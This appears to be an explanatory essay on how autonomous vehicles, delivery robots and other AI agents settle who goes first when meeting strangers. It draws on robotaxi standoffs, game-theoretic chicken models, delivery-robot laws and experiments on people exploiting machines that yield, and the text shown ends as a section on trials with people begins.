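# How AI agents should settle who gives way when they meet strangers

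## What a priority conflict between strangers is

AI agents are machines and programs that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and software assistants. They increasingly meet people and other machines they know nothing about, and sometimes both parties need something that only one can use first, such as a gap between parked cars, a lift, or a file that two programs need to edit. Usually a rule, a signal or a few words settle who goes first. When nothing does, the encounter is a priority conflict, and the agent has to decide whether to go or wait.

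Three driverless taxis got into a priority conflict in Austin, Texas, in October 2026. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a news portal's user-upload channel, describes a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. A Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi, met a Zoox, Amazon's box-shaped vehicle with no steering wheel, head-on, and Tesla's Cybercab got caught up with them. According to the person who filmed the scene, the Waymo kept inching forward and would not give way. The Cybercab tried several times to reverse out of the way, but the street stayed blocked. None of the three could exchange messages with another company's car. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post with a video of the same three makes of car, points out that manufacturers had trained these vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, but they now also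 meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

Both accounts rest on bystanders' footage, and neither records how the cars got out. According to the Chinese headline, none of the cars would give way, which seems inconsistent with a Cybercab that kept reversing. Such a meeting is unsurprising in Austin, which was then the only city where all three companies ran taxi services. About 250 Waymos were on its roads, Zoox vehicles had been there since March, and Cybercabs had been open to the public since 4 September.

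An older video shows a simpler case, in which two Waymos met at a narrow passage. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, posted it in July 2024. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), which Foerster co-wrote, describes the two cars hesitating as each tried to yield to the other. According to the paper, such caution works very well with human drivers, who will take a gap that a car leaves open, but when the other car is equally cautious, neither takes it.

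Traffic law doesn't always settle who gives way. Its priority rules depend on signs, lights, lanes and the order of arrival at a junction. On a two-way street that parked cars have narrowed to a single lane, both drivers are where they ought to be and neither has a sign to obey. A common rule tells the driver whose side is blocked to wait for oncoming traffic, but this doesn't help when cars are parked on both sides, as they were in Austin. If four cars reach an all-way stop at the same moment and each must yield to the car on its right, every driver must wait for another. Rules can also conflict. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo representative gives the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The car should not cross the double yellow line, but it should not obstruct traffic either. The representative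 also says that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

A priority conflict is an encounter in which two parties want the same space or resource, only one can have it first, and nothing has settled which. Each party can claim (go first) or yield (let the other go first). The encounter succeeds if exactly one claims. It fails if both claim and neither stops in time, which is a collision, or if neither ends up going, which is a deadlock. A deadlock can happen because both yield, as in the 2024 video, or because each blocks the other, which is closer to what the Austin footage shows.

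Many robotaxi standoffs fall outside this definition. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes an incident about a week after the three-way one, in which a Waymo turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind. The first Waymo was legally in the wrong, and the Cybercab had no room to yield anyway. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes three Waymos that blocked a street after two of them collided at low speed during a multi-point turn on a dead end. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two Waymos sitting motionless at a Miami Beach intersection while traffic built up behind them, but the clip is too short to show whether this was a priority conflict or had some other cause. People film and share these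 scenes because they are funny, so the videos show that such standoffs happen but not how often.

### The game of chicken, in seconds

The standard game theory model for encounters like these is chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each side prefers to go first, but both going is far worse than yielding. For two cars at a narrow gap, losses can be measured in seconds of delay, with a crash counted as a very long one. In this illustration, a car that goes first loses no time, and a car that yields to it loses 5 seconds. Each car loses 10 seconds if both yield and stall, and 1,000 if they crash.

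| | Car B claims | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A claims** | A loses 1,000, B loses 1,000 | A loses 0, B loses 5 |
| **Car A yields** | A loses 5, B loses 0 | A loses 10, B loses 10 |

In the textbook game, two drivers who both swerve do better than a driver who swerves alone, because neither is humiliated. At a narrow gap, however, it is worse for both cars to yield than for only one to. A car that yields to a moving car waits 5 seconds and then drives on, but if both yield, they wait and still have to get through the gap. The 10 seconds cover that whole stall, however it ends.

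Two outcomes in the table are stable. If A claims and B yields, B would do worse by claiming too (1,000 instead of 5), and A would do worse by yielding (10 instead of 0). The reverse, where B claims and A yields, is stable for the same reason. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Two strangers who look alike to each other have no reason to pick one equilibrium over the other, and if they pick differently, they crash or stall.

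There is a third equilibrium, in which both cars leave the matter to chance. Let *p* be the probability that the other car claims. Then a car's expected losses are:

- if it claims: 1,000 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 1,000*p*
- if it yields: 5 × *p* + 10 × (1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*

A car has reason to randomise only when neither option beats the other, so the two losses must be equal:

1,000*p* = 10 − 5*p*, hence 1,005*p* = 10, hence *p* = 10/1,005, or about 1%.

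The game is symmetric, so each car claims with this probability. Both yield in (995/1,005)² of meetings, or about 98%. In just under 2%, exactly one car claims and the meeting goes well. They crash about once in 10,100 meetings. Each car loses an average of 1,000 × 10/1,005, or about 9.95 seconds, which is barely better than if they stalled every time.

The cars do better with a cue, which is a difference between the parties that both can see and that can decide who goes, such as who arrived first. If both cars follow it, they don't crash, and one loses no time while the other loses 5 seconds. A car that goes first half the time loses 2.5 seconds on average, about a quarter of the nearly 10 it loses by randomising. Even a car that always goes second loses only 5 seconds each time.

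Choosing a better probability would not close this gap. Suppose a single engineer set one claiming probability *q* for both cars to minimize their average loss, which is 1,000*q*² + 5*q*(1 − *q*) + 10(1 − *q*)², or 1,005*q*² − 15*q* + 10. The best choice is *q* = 15/2,010, about 0.75%, which gives an average loss of 9.94 seconds, about a hundredth of a second less than at 1%. Retrying would not help much either. If two cars kept trying again after each stall, each claiming with a 1% probability, exactly one of them would move only after about fifty rounds on average, which is more than eight minutes at 10 seconds a stall.

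The general formula shows what drives the result. Write *C* for the loss in a crash, *D* for the loss when both yield and *Y* for the loss from yielding to a car that goes. The equilibrium probability of claiming is

*p* = *D* / (*C* + *D* − *Y*).

Raising *C* from 1,000 to 100,000 seconds, which is not too high for a crash that injures somebody, cuts *p* to about one in 10,000, and the cars then stall in 99.98% of meetings. Deadlock therefore becomes more likely as both sides take a crash more seriously. Raising the penalty for deadlock has the opposite effect. With *D* at 60 seconds instead of 10, and *C* back at 1,000, each car claims nearly 6% of the time and they crash about once in 310 meetings. In this model, an operator who penalises its cars more heavily for stalling would also cause more collisions.

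The model is a simplification, since real drivers creep, brake and watch each other instead of making one simultaneous choice, and they do not solve for *p*. The arithmetic still shows that two careful parties with identical information and no cue will usually get stuck, even if neither makes a mistake.

Hayler and colleagues based a still simpler game, Narrow Tunnel, on the two-Waymo video. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to change places, but the middle tile holds only one agent. On every turn, both agents simultaneously choose to move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves, and the game blocks any attempt to swap places across it. The pair loses one point each turn until both have arrived. Nothing in the game resembles a crash, and because the agents share a single score, neither has any reason to care which goes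 first. A priority conflict on a street combines rivalry over the gap with the problem of taking different roles. Narrow Tunnel keeps only the problem of roles, and a pair that always makes the same choice will still be stuck at the middle tile forever.

### Two makers with opposite rules

A cue helps only if both parties read it the same way. Suppose two companies run taxis in one city, and each must write a policy for narrow streets that run north to south. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The first company chooses "the northern car goes", and the second chooses "the southern car goes". Either rule would work as a convention, which is a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, even though another would have worked as well. With the losses from the chicken table, the possible meetings turn out as follows.

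| Car at the north end | Car at the south end | What happens | Losses (north, south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First maker | First maker | The northern car goes | 0, 5 |
| Second maker | Second maker | The southern car goes | 5, 0 |
| First maker | Second maker | Both claim | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Second maker | First maker | Both yield | 10, 10 |

Cars from the same fleet always settle who gives way, but every meeting between cars from different fleets fails. On a real street, two cars that both claimed priority would probably brake in time and stop nose to nose, so the third row would usually be a deadlock too, with each car blocking the other.

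Researchers have names for the two kinds of test involved. Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself, and cross-play means testing it with partners that were developed separately. Because an agent may do well in one position and badly in the other, Hayler and colleagues score cross-play as the average over both ways of assigning the roles. For the two makers, with scores written as losses per car, that gives

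½ × (1,000 + 10) = 505 seconds,

against 2.5 seconds for either fleet in self-play. Neither maker can discover the fault by testing more thoroughly at home. A million simulated meetings between its own cars will all succeed, and the better the results look, the more confident its engineers will be in a rule that fails against everybody else's cars. Hayler and colleagues found a close parallel in a signalling game between two large language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which adopted opposite conventions and each justified its own as the natural one.

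The 2024 video shows that self-play can fail as well. Both cars were Waymos, and the difficulty was that they presumably ran much the same software. If two copies of one policy see mirror-image scenes and the policy contains neither a cue nor a random element, they must make the same choice, which is always wrong at a narrow gap. Each maker in the example had solved this problem for its own fleet by adding an arbitrary element, north or south, that an outsider could not guess.

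Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for coordinating with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, with no joint training or prior communication. In the standard version of the problem, developers may agree in advance on a general training method, as long as it isn't tailored to any particular game. The two makers could therefore agree on how their cars should learn to treat unfamiliar partners, but not that the northern car goes first, since that would settle the conflict before the cars met. In practice, a rule like that might be the most sensible thing for two taxi companies to agree on, but it wouldn't cover a cyclist or a third company's car that arrived the following year.

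### One meeting or many

So far we have assumed that the parties meet only once. If the same two delivery robots pass in the same corridor every morning, they can take turns. Each then loses 0 seconds one day and 5 the next, an average of 2.5, which is as good as with any shared cue. Their cue is the memory of who went first last time. They don't need a threat of punishment to keep taking turns, because a robot that claims priority out of turn can expect the other to claim it too. Only the first meeting remains difficult, because the robots have no history to go by.

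Repeated meetings also let parties build reputations. Others may learn to get out of the way of a party that always claims priority and to take advantage of one that always yields. Reputation can affect strangers too, if they can tell what kind of stranger they have met. A pedestrian who has never seen a particular Waymo may still know how Waymos behave. Two fleets in one city likewise meet repeatedly even when the individual cars do not. Alvarez reports that more than 1,000 vehicles were registered to Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas by late October 2026, so the fleets' makers will have encounters to learn from. Hayler and colleagues place this kind of adaptation, over repeated encounters with a partner, outside the standard zero-shot problem. The hard case is a single meeting in which neither party has a record of the other and neither will meet the other again to return the favour.

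There are five competing views on what the machine should do in that case. The first is that it should always give way, because never causing a collision is worth a few seconds of waiting. The second is that it must sometimes claim its turn, because a machine known to yield every time will wait too long and get in everybody's way. The third is that whoever would lose more by waiting should go first. The fourth is that the machine should follow whatever customs people in the place already use among themselves. The fifth is that it should rely only on what any stranger could work out from the situation itself, and avoid any rule whose opposite would have worked equally well.

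## The view that the machine should always give way

On this view, a machine should yield to a person whenever the two conflict over who goes first, however long the machine has already waited. The main reason is that a collision can hurt the person but not the machine. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, she may break her hip, while the robot's owner pays at most for a repair.

The arithmetic of the game of chicken supports this caution. If the machine's designers count an injury to the person as a loss to the machine equal to 100,000 seconds of delay, claiming beats yielding only when the machine is more than about 99.99% sure that the person will wait. Few guesses about strangers are that safe. The threshold is so strict partly because players in the game can't stop once they have started. A robot that can start slowly and still stop in time runs a much smaller risk.

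Many machines also lose little by waiting. If a robot delivering a pizza stands still for 5 seconds, it delays no passenger and the customer won't notice.

Pedestrians never agreed to share the pavement with robots, either. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*, delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx mostly pushed for the state robot laws, while pedestrian and accessibility advocates and labour unions mostly opposed them. Elected legislators passed these laws, so the robots have a right to be there. But it still seems fair for the robots to do the waiting, because their companies earn money from using a public pavement.

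Finally, an unconditional rule makes a robot's behavior easy to predict and to check. An inspector can tell whether the robot obeyed the rule by watching a recording to see if a person had to wait or step aside. With a more flexible rule, the inspector would have to reconstruct what the software had estimated about the person's hurry or intentions at that moment. Under the unconditional rule, pedestrians, including blind people and five-year-olds, also don't have to guess what the machine is about to do.

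### What the law asks of delivery robots

Several US states have written a version of this rule into law. The Texas Legislature's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) requires a delivery robot to "yield the right-of-way to all other traffic, including pedestrians", and forbids it to obstruct that traffic unreasonably. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, in force since June 2022, gives a robot on a pavement or crossing all the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation requirements* is more loosely worded and requires a robot either to yield to other traffic or not to obstruct its right-of-way.

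Texas imposes the broadest duty. Robots there may also travel along the side of a road at up to 20 miles per hour, and they must yield to cars as well as pedestrians. In New Hampshire, the special duty to yield covers only pedestrians.

These provisions don't define what a robot must do to yield. It might have to stop, steer aside, or slow down early enough that nobody has to change pace. A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement has arguably yielded to the woman walking toward it, but it is also in her way, and the same laws forbid unreasonable interference without defining when interference becomes unreasonable.

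These state laws also don't settle which robot should yield when two meet. In Texas, if another robot counts as "other traffic", each must yield to the other, so obeying the law produces a deadlock. In New Hampshire, the two robots have the same rights and duties, so neither has priority.

### Crosswalk chicken

People also change their behaviour when they can rely on a rule. Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published the best-known model of this effect online in 2016 and in print in 2018. The model, which he summarises in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), treats a street crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car.

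When a human is driving, the pedestrian usually yields, even where she has the right of way, because she has far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. She knows that a self-driving car is neither, and that it will obey the law. If it has room to brake, she can step out safely, so she goes first.

The losses used above show how sharp this switch can be, though the numbers are not Millard-Ball's. If one driver in 1,000 fails to stop, a pedestrian who steps out loses an expected 100 seconds, compared with about 10 if she waits. If a driverless car fails to stop once in a million encounters, she loses an expected tenth of a second by stepping out. Her best choice changes from waiting to stepping out when the failure rate falls below one in 10,000, even if she is no bolder than before.

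Millard-Ball points out that a player who would rather die than lose has an advantage in the game of chicken, and that a driverless car can never be that player. He expects this to make cars slower in dense city centres and to shift some trips to walking and cycling. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and children could play in residential streets.

He thinks this could be good for cities. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, a Maclean's article based on an interview with him, likens the outcome to the streets of the horse-drawn era, where people traded, met and played. Cars ended that era mainly because they were dangerous. In 1925 alone, cars and trucks killed 7,000 children in the United States. If pedestrians keep out of the road today because they fear death, a machine that removes that fear lets them use the street as they once did. On this argument, pedestrian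 priority is a benefit of the rule, even though it makes cars slower.

Millard-Ball allows that cities may not accept this drawback. They could put up fences, remove crossings or enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, and legislators could excuse driverless cars from liability when a pedestrian is at fault. Some people might also keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still frighten pedestrians out of the way. His model is based on reasoning about incentives, not on observations of pedestrians. He had not tested it himself by stepping in front of a driverless car; he says in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he wants to but always sees them too late.

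### The freezing robot problem

Engineers treat the same prediction as a fault to fix. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review by researchers at Leeds and Lincoln, describes pedestrians who learn that a vehicle always stops for them and eventually push in front of it every time, so that in a busy area it makes no progress. The review calls this the "freezing robot problem", a term from Trautman and Krause's 2010 work. For the same reason, a player who always yields makes no progress in "sequential chicken", a step-by-step version of the game of chicken that Camara, Cosar and colleagues tested in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*.

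How badly a machine freezes depends on how many people pass. Suppose people arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, and each of them goes first. The car needs *g* seconds with nobody arriving before it can go. A standard result for random arrivals gives its average wait:

average wait = (*e*^(*λg*) − 1) / *λ* − *g*.

If the car needs 5 clear seconds, the waits are as follows.

| People arriving | Average wait for the car |
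|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| One every second | 2 minutes 22 seconds |
| Two every second | About 3 hours |

A car that always gives way would lose almost no time on a suburban street but could be stuck for an evening outside a stadium. The delay also depends heavily on how many people insist on going first. If half the people in the last row held back when they saw the car, only one person a second would get in its way, and the average wait would drop from three hours to less than two and a half minutes. The objection is therefore strong only if most people in a crowd would take priority every time.

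### Whether people take advantage

The Leeds and Lincoln review supports this with a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model. People don't always do what they say they would. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and convoys of automated trucks, lists two earlier experiments from Delft with different results. In a simulation, 60 participants expressed a significantly stronger intention to cross in front of driverless cars than in front of human-driven ones. The other, with 24 participants, used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls a machine that seems to run itself. It showed no significant difference in the smallest gap people would accept, although a trial of that size could easily miss a modest difference.

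In laboratory games, people make choices with money at stake instead of stating their intentions. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with participants from an online labour market. Each participant played one game, once, with either an anonymous person or an AI. The AI cooperated about as often as people in the same role had. In the main experiments, participants read that its developers wanted it to reason like a human.

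| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final move | 43% | 22% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the study's version of Chicken, cooperating means yielding. If both players yield, they get 70 points each. If one claims and the other yields, the one who claims gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both claim, they get nothing. Participants expected the AI to yield about as often as a human (70% and 67%), so distrust does not explain why fewer of them yielded to it. Against a partner who yields 70% of the time, claiming earns 70 points on average and yielding earns 55. Most people still yielded and gave up those 15 points, but they did so less often for a machine than for a human.

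The Chicken result is fairly fragile. It passed a one-sided statistical test but would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided one. When the researchers repeated the game with new descriptions of the AI, more people yielded. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

The difference was much larger in the Trust game, which is closer to the situation of a pedestrian who sees that a car has already stopped. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. The second player knows that her partner has taken a risk on her. Three quarters of second players chose 70 points each when the partner was human, but only a third did when it was an AI. The Reciprocity game, in which a player can exploit a partner who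 has just done her a favour, gave a similar result, and players who exploited their partner felt less guilty if it was an AI.

People took advantage of the machine when doing so earned them more points, but they do not seem to have been motivated by a desire to beat it. In the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than she would have by cooperating, and people cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human.

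Even a modest change of this kind could matter in a crowd. If the share of people who claim rose from 31% to 44%, as in the Chicken experiment, a car that always yields would wait 86 seconds on average instead of 29 where two people arrive every second. The percentages won't be the same on a street. A player who crashes in the game loses the 20 points, or 40 cents, she would have had for yielding, so a crash there is much less frightening than a real one. But a car that always yields would remove most of the fear of a real crash, and the AI in the game yielded less reliably than that.

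How people treat machines also seems to vary by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 participants in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players. Among second players in the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI. This gap was 10 percentage points, compared with 41 in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese showed practically no gap. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans who had done the same rated theirs at 0.7.

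The abstract's claim that exploitation is absent in Japan is too strong. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they saw there. There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least for the Trust game; the researchers did not repeat Chicken.

There is some evidence that drivers on the road treat driverless cars differently from human-driven ones. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings Waymo released for research. They found 706 cases where a human driver changed lanes directly in front of a Waymo and 3,172 where a human driver did so in front of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. The difference remained when they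 compared only cases with similar speeds.

They offer two compatible explanations. Drivers may push in because they know the Waymo will give way, or they may sense, correctly, that a car which brakes reliably needs less room. The details support the first explanation less clearly than the headline figure does. The most aggressive cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% of cases against 14.4%). The car cutting in was also typically faster than the car behind it, by a median of 6.9 kilometres per hour in front of Waymos and 3.8 in front of other cars, so it was already pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues also warn that Waymos keep longer distances from the car ahead, and that this may create the openings drivers use.

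Several researchers have seen people make way for robots on pavements. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, reports that pedestrians typically step aside or slow down while the robot keeps to its path, and calls this pattern "robot privilege". The robots honked or played voice messages almost exclusively at people, and quietly drove around dogs, signs and boxes. One shop owner recalled being honked at while standing in front of a robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews earlier fieldwork in which bystanders also cleared space for robots, and in Tallinn passers-by helped robots stuck in snow. Children sometimes interfered with a robot once they discovered they could play with its sensors.

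None of these street observations involves a machine that people know will always yield. A robot that honks at pedestrians does not always yield, and neither does a Waymo. In Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, a journalist named Fowler describes recording more than a dozen Waymos in a week that failed to stop while he was crossing a street. Waymo told him its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. The company has since moved further from unconditional yielding. Chris Ludwick, one of its product directors, told The Wall Street Journal that it had to make its cars "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco, because the city gets so busy. This is consistent with cautious cars getting stuck because there are so many people, but he gave no figures on how often people had taken advantage of the more timid cars.

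The freezing robot problem is therefore a reasonable prediction with partial support. The laboratory results make it likely that many people, at least in the United States, would take advantage of a machine that always gives way. The field studies suggest that habit and politeness, or uncertainty about what the machine will do, still hold many of them back. That uncertainty would fade as people got used to a machine that always gave way.

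### Who should do the waiting

Defenders of the rule can narrow it so that the machine always yields to people on foot or on bicycles but not to cars. The argument from injury is strongest for pedestrians and cyclists, since a steel frame and airbags protect drivers, and the narrower rule gives motorists nothing to exploit. New Hampshire's law for pavement robots is close to this. But the narrower rule does nothing about crowds of pedestrians, which cause the freezing, and people in cars can be hurt too.

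They can also accept the delay. If people crossing freely make a shopping street impassable for cars, a city can decide that cars shouldn't be there, and Millard-Ball suggests moving drop-off points to the edge of busy districts. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay on pedestrians who step out in front of robotaxis, sharply criticizes this reply. Its author expects small delays to add up until buses, deliveries and ambulances are stuck as well, and would rather make it shameful to cut in front of a robotaxi, as smoking in restaurants became. The essay rests on anecdotes, so the breakdown it describes is a conjecture, but it is right that the delays would also fall on people other than the robotaxi's passengers.

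A robot carrying a pizza can wait without delaying almost anyone else, but a taxi has a passenger and often a queue of cars behind it. If the passenger and ten drivers in the queue each wait 5 seconds so that one pedestrian doesn't have to, eleven people lose a total of 55 seconds to save her 5. Users quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) already complain of hesitation that keeps the car from moving at all. The passenger may be a nurse on her way to a shift, and she didn't choose how the car behaves any more than the pedestrian did. A broken hip is still far worse than a few seconds' delay, so the rule is easy to defend wherever there is a real chance of hitting someone, but less so when the pedestrian is standing safely on the kerb and would gladly let the car pass.

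The rule also doesn't settle who goes first when both parties follow it. Two machines that always yield will stall every time they meet, as the two Waymos in the 2024 video did for a while. If their makers limit the rule to meeting people, the machines still need another rule for meeting each other.

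## The view that the machine must sometimes claim its turn

On this view, a machine that shares space with people must sometimes go first, and people must know that it might. Its defenders accept that an injury is far worse than a delay, but to keep the machine from freezing, they want pedestrians to have some of the doubt about whether it will give way that they have about human drivers.

With the losses used earlier for the street crossing, a pedestrian is better off waiting if the chance that the car will not stop for her exceeds one in 10,000. Even a car that stopped in 9,998 of every 10,000 such meetings would therefore give her a reason to let it pass. Because she would then usually wait, the car would seldom have to carry on in front of anyone. Game theorists call this a credible threat, one that the other side has good reason to believe.

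*Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) cites trials of driverless minibuses in European cities as a sign of what happens without such a threat. The buses stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them. Within days, some pedestrians had apparently noticed and were stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. Interruptions at that rate are a nuisance, but they are far too rare to keep a bus from moving.

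### Sequential chicken

In the ordinary game of chicken, each side makes one choice without seeing the other's. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the game into a series of choices, so that each side can watch the other and react. In their model, sequential chicken, two players approach a crossing point at right angles, each along a row of boxes. On every turn, both choose a speed at the same moment. FAST moves a player two boxes, and SLOW moves it one. Neither can swerve, stop or send a message. Both want to get across quickly, and both lose heavily if they collide. Each knows that delay and collision are as bad for the other as for itself.

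Wherever the players stand after a turn, they face another, shorter game of the same kind. The worth of a choice is therefore the worth of the game it leads to. If *v*(*y*, *x*) is what the players can expect when they are *y* and *x* boxes away, then *v*(*y*, *x*) is the equilibrium value of a small game with these four outcomes:

| | Second player SLOW | Second player FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **First player SLOW** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
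| **First player FAST** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

Nobody can fill in this table at the start, but the values at the crossing are known, so one can work backwards from there. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, measure every loss in seconds and count a crash whenever both players are in box 1 or box 0 at the same time. They use two boxes because a FAST player could jump over a single one. They set the loss from a crash at 100 seconds for their own vehicle, and the example below uses that figure with turns of one second. A player who goes SLOW for a turn falls one box behind and loses the half second it takes to catch up.

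Take two players, A and B, who are both three boxes away. If both go FAST, they land in box 1 together and crash. If both go SLOW, they land in box 2, and any move from there puts both of them in the crossing, so they crash a turn later. Only a split works. If A goes SLOW and B goes FAST, B is out of the crossing by the time A enters it. The losses, with A's first, are:

| Three boxes away | B FAST | B SLOW |
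|---|---|---|
| **A FAST** | 100, 100 | 0, 0.5 |
| **A SLOW** | 0.5, 0 | 100.5, 100.5 |

Let *s* be the probability that the other player goes SLOW. A player's expected losses are:

- FAST: 100 × (1 − *s*)
- SLOW: 100.5 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.5 + 100*s*

They are equal when *s* = 99.5/200, or just under 50%. Each player's expected loss is then 50.25 seconds, which goes into the table for the step before.

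Suppose A and B are both four boxes away. If both go SLOW, they reach the game just solved, for a loss of 0.5 + 50.25 = 50.75 seconds. If both go FAST, they reach box 2 and are certain to crash. If only A goes SLOW, A reaches box 3 and B reaches box 2. A must then go SLOW again to stay out of B's way, so yielding delays A by a full second.

| Four boxes away | B FAST | B SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| **A FAST** | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
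| **A SLOW** | 1, 0 | 50.75, 50.75 |

FAST now costs 100 × (1 − *s*) and SLOW costs 50.75 × *s* + (1 − *s*). They are equal at *s* = 99/149.75, or 66%, and the expected loss falls to 33.9 seconds. Carrying on in the same way gives:

| Boxes away, both players level | Chance that each yields on this turn | Chance that they end up crashing | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3% | 0.4% | 1.0 seconds |
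| 14 | 25% | 0.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 | 52% | 1.9% | 2.6 seconds |
| 6 | 61% | 12.5% | 13.2 seconds |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 33.9 seconds |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50.3 seconds |

Soni and Fox describe a chance of yielding that climbs gradually towards one half as the players approach each other. When a crash is this bad and the grid this coarse, the chance rises above one half and returns to it at the last step. In both cases the players rarely yield at a distance and often yield close up. From ten boxes out, one of them gives way in time in about 98% of meetings. The players are alike, so a machine that plays this way goes first in about half of those meetings.

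Position acts as a signal here. The players are stuck only while they are level. Once B has gone FAST and A has gone SLOW, both can see that B is one box ahead. If A is in box 3 and B is in box 2, for example, A would crash by going FAST whatever B did, so A waits and B can safely go first. Moving ahead is a believable way to claim priority because it is risky. If A had also gone FAST, both would have been closer to a crash and still level.

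### What the result depends on

Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both sides must include some chance of a collision. The calculation supports this, but it also shows how much of that chance comes from the rule against stopping. Soni and Fox left complete stops out of sequential chicken so that every game would end. As a result, two players who keep yielding to each other roll slowly into a crash, whereas in the chicken table for two cars at a narrow gap, both yielding meant a 10-second stall.

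Oddly, caution barely helps players who are already close. If the penalty for a crash is a million seconds instead of 100, two level players ten boxes out still crash in about 1.8% of meetings, hardly less than before. Having more turns in which to break the tie helps much more. With the same million-second penalty, players who start twenty boxes out crash in roughly one in 7,000 meetings. A real car that can brake to a halt is in a much better position than either player, though if the other party halts too, they are deadlocked again.

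The players also have to be equally close, or unable to tell who is closer. Soni and Fox note that with very small boxes and perfect knowledge of each other's positions, one player would always be slightly closer and would go first, so there would be no game. They argue that real contests arise because each side is a little unsure where the other is. A machine whose sensors are better than a person's eyes may detect who is ahead when the person can't tell.

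Each small game has two further equilibria, in which A always yields or B always does, and strangers have no shared history from which to work out which one they are in. Fox and colleagues therefore proposed a selection method called meta-strategy convergence. As Camara and colleagues summarise it in their floor-grid study, a player first discards dominated equilibria and, where possible, the lopsided ones, then mixes the rest in equal parts. The player then adjusts the mixture by simulating play against itself until the mixture settles. Two rational strangers who follow this method should arrive at the same answer without talking. For equal players, that answer is the randomised equilibrium worked out above.

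Published accounts differ on what happens when the two sides are unequal, as a pedestrian and a car are. According to *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, the weaker party yields more often. According to Soni and Fox, the pedestrian yields as often as before and the car yields less. In a randomised equilibrium, each side yields just often enough to make the other indifferent between yielding and going, so its chance of yielding depends on the other side's payoffs. A pedestrian's greater fear of a crash would therefore not, by itself, make her yield more. Whether she does must depend on which equilibrium the players settle on.

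In both accounts, whoever has less to lose has the advantage. The 2022 review observes that it can therefore be rational for people who value their time to buy a heavy SUV, at least until everyone else does, and suggests taxing them for it. A delivery robot with nobody on board has less to lose than any driver, which on these accounts is a reason for it to go, although the argument from injury, if it is right, makes the same fact a reason for it to wait.

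### Trials with people

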